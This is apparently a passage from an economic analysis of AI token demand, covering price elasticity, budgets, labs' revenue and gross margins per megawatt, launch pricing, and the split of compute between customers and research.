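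This makes a simple calculation of *e* almost meaningless. Worldwide token counts have been growing about tenfold a year. Zhang and Zhang find that the price of a given level of capability falls by 71% a year, while the average price paid falls by only 17%. If lower prices caused all the growth, *e* would be about 1.9 by the first measure and about 12 by the second. Neither is a believable estimate of the response to price, since new users and better models must account for some of the growth.

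In the formula, greater capability increases the number of tasks that people want done at any given price. Suppose a new model halves *k* and also doubles that number by doing new kinds of work. With *e* = 0.5, token demand rises by 41%, but it would fall by 29% from the efficiency gain alone. A lab forecasting its load after a launch needs only the combined effect, because it releases both improvements together. But it shouldn't expect the same growth if it later just shortens that model's answers.

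### Budgets and people's time

A customer with a fixed budget behaves as if *e* were 1. Suppose an engineer can spend up to $300 a day on tokens and each task costs $3, so the engineer can run 100 tasks. If the next model halves the tokens per task, the engineer can run 200 tasks with the same number of tokens. But if only 150 tasks are worth doing, spending falls to $225 and token use falls by a quarter.

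Companies paid much more attention to these budgets in 2026. By June, the experts Fortune spoke to thought "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible, was over at technology companies like Meta. YipitData's *What Can Nearly 2 Quadrillion Annualized Tokens Tell Us About LLM Pricing* (2026) calls controlling token costs one of the year's most important themes in AI. Many companies now track their token spending and compare it with results such as finished software features, according to Business Report's *How 'tokenomics' is forcing companies to rethink going all-in on AI*. Some add token spending to their staff costs and judge the two together.

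It is much less clear how many companies set hard spending caps, or how high the caps are. Managers may also lower a cap if they see the same work getting done for half the money, or raise it if they see that the extra tasks pay for themselves.

People's time could limit demand more than the price of tokens does. Someone has to describe each task and check the result, so the full cost of a task includes that person's pay. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the average request in the coding log that Zhu and colleagues collected would cost about $1. If a developer who costs $60 an hour spends nine minutes setting up the request and checking the answer, the full cost is about $10, and halving the tokens lowers it only to $9.50.

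Even with *e* = 1.5, the developer would hand over 8% more tasks, and token use would fall by 46%. For small changes, token demand rises only if *e* times the tokens' share of the full cost exceeds 1. Here that share is 10%, so *e* would have to exceed 10.

A more reliable model could raise token use far more. If the developer needed half as much time and the model used as many tokens as before, the full cost would fall to $5.50. With *e* = 1.5, the developer would then hand over about 2.5 times as many tasks, and token use would rise by the same factor. A Jevons effect is most likely in programs that run without anyone checking each result, because tokens make up most of their cost.

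Demand would also have to keep growing for years, because efficiency gains compound. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) considers a case where the industry's capacity grows 2.6-fold by 2029 while the data chips must move per token falls by about 30% a year. If token use grows 1.5-fold a year, only about 45% of the capacity is in use by 2029. If it doubles every year, supply and demand roughly balance, and if it grows 2.5-fold a year, capacity stays short throughout. These are scenarios, and recent growth in token use from agents is well above all three rates. But if models also halved their tokens per task over the three years to 2029, the number of tasks would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year to keep token use doubling.

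### How to measure the response

A lab could test whether new demand fills the freed capacity by giving some companies the current model and others a version that succeeds just as often with half the tokens, at the same price per token. It should assign whole companies at random, since colleagues share budgets, and keep usage limits loose enough that nobody reaches them. The lab would then count tasks and tokens for several months. It would also need to know how much the companies used rival models, so that it didn't mistake switching for new demand.

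A third group could keep the current model at half the price per token. Its cost per task would match the second group's, so if only cost mattered, both groups would run the same number of tasks. Any extra tasks in the second group would come from shorter waits.

Some past changes come close to such a test. When Anthropic temporarily lowered the default effort in Claude Code, the number of tokens per task changed while the model and price stayed the same. But answer quality also changed, and Anthropic tightened its peak-hour limits before it restored the old default. The new tokenizer in Opus 4.7 is no better as a test, because it came with a new model and higher limits.

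OpenAI's 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna in July 2026, which Tunguz describes, was large enough to distinguish between the theories. If nothing else had changed, token use would have grown about 2.2-fold at *e* = 0.5, fivefold at *e* = 1 and 11-fold at *e* = 1.5. Luna's traffic alone wouldn't be enough to tell which is right, because some of it would come from customers leaving Sol or a competitor's model. OpenAI could check its own records for customers who left Sol and for how many requests it had been turning away before the cut. To check for customers who left a competitor's model, it would need their bills from other labs.

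## What a more efficient model is worth to the lab

Even if a lab knew exactly how customers would respond to a more efficient model, it would have to decide what to charge for it and whether to use the freed chips to serve customers. Both decisions depend on how much a chip earns.

### Revenue and cost per megawatt

The industry measures data centers by the electrical power they draw, so analysts often express a lab's finances per megawatt. Revenue per megawatt is what customers pay the lab in a year, divided by the megawatts its chips draw. Cost per megawatt is what the lab pays to use a megawatt of chips for a year. If a megawatt costs $12 million and brings in $48 million, the gross margin is 75%.

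Analyst Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis gave the best-known estimates in August 2026, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. He estimated that computing power cost about $10–15 million per megawatt and that Anthropic's revenue had gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. He gave other revenue figures in the same interview, putting the labs' revenue at $30–40 million per megawatt at one point and Anthropic's above $60 million at another.

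The estimate also depends on which chips it counts. Chips that run experiments bring in no revenue, so if a lab uses 40% of its power to serve customers, its revenue per megawatt is 2.5 times as high when the estimate counts only the chips that serve customers as when it counts all of them.

According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its spending on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 times in the third. Revenue of $50 million on a cost of $10–15 million would be 3.3 to 5 times the cost, so the $50 million can't be an average over all of Anthropic's chips. But if 40% of the spending went to serving customers, as Dylan Patel estimates for a typical lab, revenue was 5.2 times the cost of serving them in the second quarter and 4.3 times in the third.

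The power figures give a similar result. Dylan Patel puts Anthropic at a little under 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and more than 5 at the end. If it averaged 3.5 gigawatts in the third quarter, its annualized revenue of $68 billion comes to $19 million per megawatt overall and $48 million per megawatt serving customers. Its computing bill comes to about $11 million per megawatt. Both of Patel's estimates therefore look reasonable, as long as the revenue figure excludes research chips.

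An earlier SemiAnalysis estimate fits less well. Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*, put Anthropic's second-quarter revenue at about $42 million per megawatt of total computing power. At 2 gigawatts, that would come to $84 billion a year, more than Anthropic was earning even in the third quarter.

SemiAnalysis also forecast a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion, but Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The loss included a $2.0 billion charge, unrelated to chips, for matching employees' charitable donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

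OpenAI earned much less per megawatt in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites leaked audited accounts that show revenue of $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion. OpenAI's power grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during the year. At the midpoint of 1.25 gigawatts, revenue was about $10 million per megawatt overall, or $21 million per megawatt serving customers if half the chips were used for that. Free users account for some of the difference, since they use chips and pay nothing.

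### What the accounts say about margins

Anthropic's filing gives no token volumes and no revenue or cost per token, as Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. It also doesn't report how much of the capacity under contract is in use. Outsiders can't calculate the gross margin without knowing how much of the computing bill went to customers, but they can work out what it would be for any given share:

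| Share of computing bill spent on customers | Gross margin, second quarter | Gross margin, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 86% | 83% |
| 40% | 81% | 77% |
| 50% | 76% | 71% |
| 60% | 71% | 65% |
| 100% | 52% | 42% |

Computing is the only direct cost included in the table, so the true margins are somewhat lower. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic records the full price of those sales as revenue, and the cloud companies take a share that Anthropic doesn't disclose.

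Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) estimated a second-quarter margin of about 44%. That is below what Anthropic would have earned even if every chip had served customers, so it was probably too low unless the cloud companies' cut is very large. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated in May that the margin had risen from −94% in 2024 to 38% in 2025 and the mid-60s in 2026. If computing were the only cost, a second-quarter margin of 65% would mean that serving customers took 73% of the computing bill. The highest figure is the 85% in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If that is the margin on serving customers, serving them took only about 31% of the bill.

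### A model that needs half the tokens

Suppose a lab pays $12 million a year for a megawatt of chips and uses it to complete 48 million tasks at $1 each. It then releases a model that needs half the tokens per task and the same chip time per token. The result depends on whether the fleet is full and on what the lab does to the price of a token:

| Situation | Tasks | Price per task | Revenue | Gross margin |
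|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, full fleet | 48 million | $1.00 | $48 million | 75% |
| Full fleet, same token price | 96 million | $0.50 | $48 million | 75% |
| Full fleet, token price up 50% | 96 million | $0.75 | $72 million | 83% |
| Full fleet, token price doubled | 96 million | $1.00 | $96 million | 88% |
| Same number of tasks, same token price | 48 million | $0.50 | $24 million | 50% |
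| Same number of tasks, token price doubled | 48 million | $1.00 | $48 million | 75% |

If the chips stay fully used and the lab keeps the token price the same, the lab earns the same as before and customers get twice as much work for their money. To earn more, the lab has to charge more per token. The rows with higher prices assume there is still enough demand at those prices to keep the chips busy.

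When customers have no more tasks to give the lab, the same model halves its revenue, and the lab still owes $12 million for the chips. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this obligation to an airline's lease payments, which begin when the planes arrive, whether or not the seats are filled. Anthropic typically signs for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and Kahn warns that these commitments would reduce its margins if demand slowed. A more efficient model could have the same effect even if no customers left.

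Subscribers pay the same fee however few tokens they use, so each token saved on their work reduces the cost of serving them. The lab gains money from this only if it can use the freed chips or stop paying for them. In the example, serving subscribers with the new model frees half a megawatt, which is worth $6 million if the lab can give up chips at the long-term price. It is worth more if the lab can stop renting at short notice. According to Dylan Patel, SpaceX has charged Anthropic and Google $25–40 million per megawatt, which makes the half megawatt worth $12.5–20 million. If API customers are waiting, the lab can sell them the same capacity for $24 million.

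Free users are the simplest case, because they pay no fees and every token they don't need is a saving for the lab. The lab also saves when most subscribers need fewer tokens, but not when the small group who always use up their allowance do, since they will use the saved tokens for more tasks.

### Do launch prices follow these incentives?

A lab whose chips are all in use has good reason to charge more per token when a new model needs fewer tokens per task. Two launches described earlier seem to fit this pattern. Claude Mythos Preview used a fifth of Opus 4.6's tokens on a web-search test but cost five times as much per token, so customers paid about the same per task. GPT-6 Astra used a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's tokens on coding tasks, but customers still paid 15% more per task.

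But the new models may also have been larger, and a lab that was just passing on the cost of the extra chip time would raise the token price too. We can't distinguish between the two explanations from prices alone.

Comparing rivals at the same moment is a better test, because a lab that priced purely by the task would charge more per token than a competitor whose equally good model used more tokens. But OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the same base price per token as Claude Fable 5.1, though Astra matched Fable's score on the Intelligence Index with about a third of the output tokens. A task cost 43% as much on Astra, so OpenAI could have charged 2.3 times as much per token and still matched Anthropic's price per task. It may have wanted to win customers from Anthropic, or it may have had spare computing capacity. By the end of November, both labs' flagships cost $8 per million input tokens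 and $40 per million output tokens.

Anthropic's accounts also show falling prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. Without them, all else equal, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%. The loss was modest, but it came in a quarter when Anthropic was paying a premium for extra chips, which is when a lab should find it easiest to raise prices.

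How a lab charges also affects how much effort it should put into making its models concise. A lab that sells by the token and has idle chips earns more from a wordy model, at least until customers compare their bills, while a lab with many subscribers and free users loses money on every unnecessary sentence. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues note that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from the API and large companies, whereas OpenAI depends more on consumers. OpenAI's flagship model is also terser than Anthropic's, as this would predict. But this is only one comparison, and Anthropic had no idle chips for much of 2026, so a wordier model would not have brought in more revenue during that time.

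### How revenue can grow faster than computing power

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. The leading labs' computing power, by contrast, has roughly tripled each year, by Dwarkesh Patel's reckoning. Revenue can grow faster than chips in three ways, which a simple formula makes clear:

revenue = amount of computing power × price of computing power × share used for customers / (1 − gross margin)

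If revenue grows tenfold while computing power triples, revenue per unit of computing power has to rise by a factor of about 3.3. The lab can achieve this by passing on higher chip costs, moving chips from research to customers, raising its margin, or a combination of these.

To explain one year of tenfold growth on its own, the margin would have to rise from the 38% that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate for 2025 to 81%. That is plausible, because the earlier table gives a margin of 81% for the second quarter of 2026 if 40% of the computing bill went to serving customers.

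A lab can reach 81% by charging 3.3 times as much for each task. It can also reach 81% by keeping the price per task the same and cutting the chip time per task by 70%, provided customers want the 3.3 times as many tasks that the same chips can then complete. An efficient model is worth the most to a lab in the second case, because revenue can grow faster than the supply of chips without a price increase.

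A second year of this growth would be much harder. The margin would have to rise from 81% to 94%, so customers would be paying about $18 for every dollar's worth of computing power. A competitor could charge half as much and still have a margin of 89%. If a competitor had a comparable model, growth would have to slow down or come from more expensive chips or a larger share of computing power for customers.

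### Expensive chips and the best model

By one argument, expensive chips would protect the best model from competition. The argument rests on the Alchian–Allen effect, which the economists Armen Alchian and William Allen used to explain why growers ship their best apples to distant cities. If a good apple costs $1 at the orchard and an ordinary one costs 50 cents, the good one is twice as expensive. Adding 50 cents of shipping to each makes the prices $1.50 and $1, so the good apple is only 50% more expensive, and distant buyers choose it more often.

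In AI, the cost of chips works like the cost of shipping. Suppose two models each need one chip-hour to do a job, and the labs charge $3 on top of the chip cost for the better model and $1 for the other. When chips rent for $2 an hour, the job costs $5 or $3, so the better model costs 67% more. When chips rent for $20 an hour, the job costs $23 or $21, so the better model costs only about 10% more, and few customers would accept a worse answer to save so little.

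A more efficient model also saves chip-hours. If it needs one chip-hour for a job that takes a rival three, the job costs $2 of chip time instead of $6 at the low rent, so the lab can add up to $4 before its model becomes the more expensive choice. At the high rent, it can add up to $40. The lab's highest possible gross margin is two-thirds at either rent, so expensive chips increase the dollars it can earn per job but not the percentage.

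A lab also might not keep those dollars, since the owners of the chips can raise the rent. In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel wondered why a chip rents for so much less than a lab can earn with it. SpaceX has closed part of that gap by building data centers first and selling the capacity once it was scarce. Dylan Patel still expects most computing power to cost less than $20 million per megawatt at the end of 2027. Most builders must sign a customer before they can borrow the money, so they can't hold out for a higher price. If that is right, chips will not become expensive enough for the Alchian–Allen effect to matter much before 2028.

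### The case for low margins

Evans thinks the labs are instead heading toward selling a commodity at a low margin. About half a dozen companies make leading models. They use mostly the same science and training data, and they get mostly the same results. Nothing yet locks customers in the way a social network does. Meta and Elon Musk's AI company both returned to the leading group within six months, which suggests that a newcomer with enough money can still catch up.

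Evans again uses mobile networks as a warning. They now earn about a trillion dollars a year and carry vastly more data than they did 20 years ago, yet their share prices have stayed roughly flat because the companies that built services on them captured the value. Even a near-monopoly may not help much. TSMC, which makes almost all of the most advanced chips, earned $53 billion last year, less than half of Apple's profit. Evans doesn't claim to know how AI will turn out, but argues that something would have to change for the labs to keep high margins.

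Open models also push prices down. Dylan Patel says that at $10–15 million per megawatt, almost anyone can rent a rack of Nvidia chips, install Kimi and earn more than the rack costs. Customers whose work Kimi can handle have little reason to pay a leading lab several times as much. But the companies serving Kimi also compete for chips, which raises the labs' costs and, by the Alchian–Allen argument, favors the better models. Abundant, cheap open models therefore hurt the labs most when chips are cheap too.

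Customers still pay for the newest models. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, finds that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue. This shows that a lead is worth a great deal of money, but also that a lab has to earn it again about twice a year. Dylan Patel similarly argues that if regulation stops the labs from releasing their best models, other models will catch up with the ones on sale and revenue per megawatt will stop rising.

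So far the accounts don't look like those of a commodity business. Anthropic's operating margin, excluding stock-based pay and the donation charges, fell from 19% to 15% in the third quarter, but Nolan attributes this largely to the expensive short-term chips. Evans's forecast is about what happens once chips are plentiful, so it can't be tested during a shortage.

Efficiency would still be valuable in a commodity market. If competition pushed the price of a task down to an ordinary lab's cost, a lab that needed half the chip time would earn a 50% gross margin while its rivals earned none. It would keep that margin only until its rivals became as efficient.

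### Customers or research

A lab can use the capacity that a more efficient model frees for research instead of selling it. Epoch AI estimates that research got more than half of OpenAI's computing power in 2024, before an even split between research and customers in 2025. Dylan Patel estimates that a leading lab uses 40% of its computing power for customers, 50% for research and 10% for developing the models it releases.

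Little of the research share goes to the large training runs that get the most attention. Dylan Patel says the main training run for Mythos used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. For a lab with 2 gigawatts, that is under 2% of a year's computing power. Most of the remaining research computing power goes to experiments with new designs, data and training methods, and researchers can nearly always think of more to run. A lab is therefore unlikely to leave chips idle for long, even if its customers don't need them.

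Dylan Patel expects research to take up a growing share of labs' computing power and thinks the shift has already begun. Most people expect the share used to serve customers to grow instead. The evidence for Patel's view is that Anthropic added more computing power every month, while the amount of revenue it added each month leveled off over the summer. If each chip serving customers earned as much as before, a larger share of the new chips must have gone to research.

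That condition is doubtful. Anthropic cut some prices and disappointed some users during the period, so its chips may have been earning less. The accounts are consistent with either a steady margin on serving customers or a lower one. If serving customers took 40% of the computing bill in the second quarter, the margin was 81%. If that margin held in the third quarter, the customers' share of the bill fell to 33%, but if the share stayed at 40%, the margin fell to 77%. The expensive short-term chips would have lowered the margin anyway.

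The prospectus suggests that Anthropic puts a high value on research. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI speed up its own development, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails. Rijo writes that, according to the amended version, Anthropic may soon meet its safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI.

### What an experiment costs

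The opportunity cost of using a chip for research is the revenue it could have earned from customers. The lab pays for the chip either way, so the rent doesn't affect the comparison. If a megawatt of chips would bring in $48 million a year from waiting customers, a year of experiments on those chips must add at least that much in future revenue to be worthwhile. If no customers are waiting, the experiments cost the lab nothing extra.

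A lab may therefore turn away paying customers even though serving them would be profitable. Suppose it has 1,000 megawatts, with 400 for customers and 600 for research, and releases a model that needs half the tokens per task. It can now do the same work for customers with 200 megawatts and move the other 200 to research, which gives its researchers a third more computing power. The lab then serves half as many tokens to customers, even if it has a long waiting list.

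The lab's total token count might not fall. Dylan Patel expects much of the computing power for training to be used to run models, as happens in reinforcement learning. Researchers also use the lab's models for their own work, and OpenAI runs its fastest mode for staff as well as customers. The freed chips could keep producing as many tokens as before, but a count of customers' usage would not include them.

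If there is a backlog, moving the 200 megawatts to research costs the lab $9.6 billion a year in sales at an unchanged token price, or $19.2 billion if it could have doubled the price and still sold everything. Greater efficiency frees chips for research, but as long as customers are waiting and will pay more per token, it also increases the sales the lab gives up for each experiment. The lab will move the chips to research only if it expects the experiments to be worth more than the lost sales, or if it runs out of customers.

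Anthropic's chip rentals suggest roughly how much it values research. It rented chips from SpaceX for at least $25 million per megawatt, by Dylan Patel's figures, while using many other chips for experiments. If a megawatt of research had been worth less than that, Anthropic could have used some of the experimental chips to serve customers and rented fewer. This assumes it could have switched them quickly enough, which may not be true for work tied to a particular kind of chip.

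Outside shareholders may be less willing than a lab's leaders to give up revenue for training. Dwarkesh Patel imagines a lab with 20 gigawatts of computing power that wants to raise the share used for training from 60% to 70%. If each gigawatt could earn $100 billion a year, the lab would be asking investors to give up $200 billion in annual revenue. Dylan Patel thinks the executives and boards of both Anthropic and OpenAI would do it because they expect a more capable model to be worth more than the lost sales. Anthropic's outside shareholders would have little power to stop them. According to Strauss and O'Reilly, the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters after the company's listing, and an independent trust will choose four of the seven directors.
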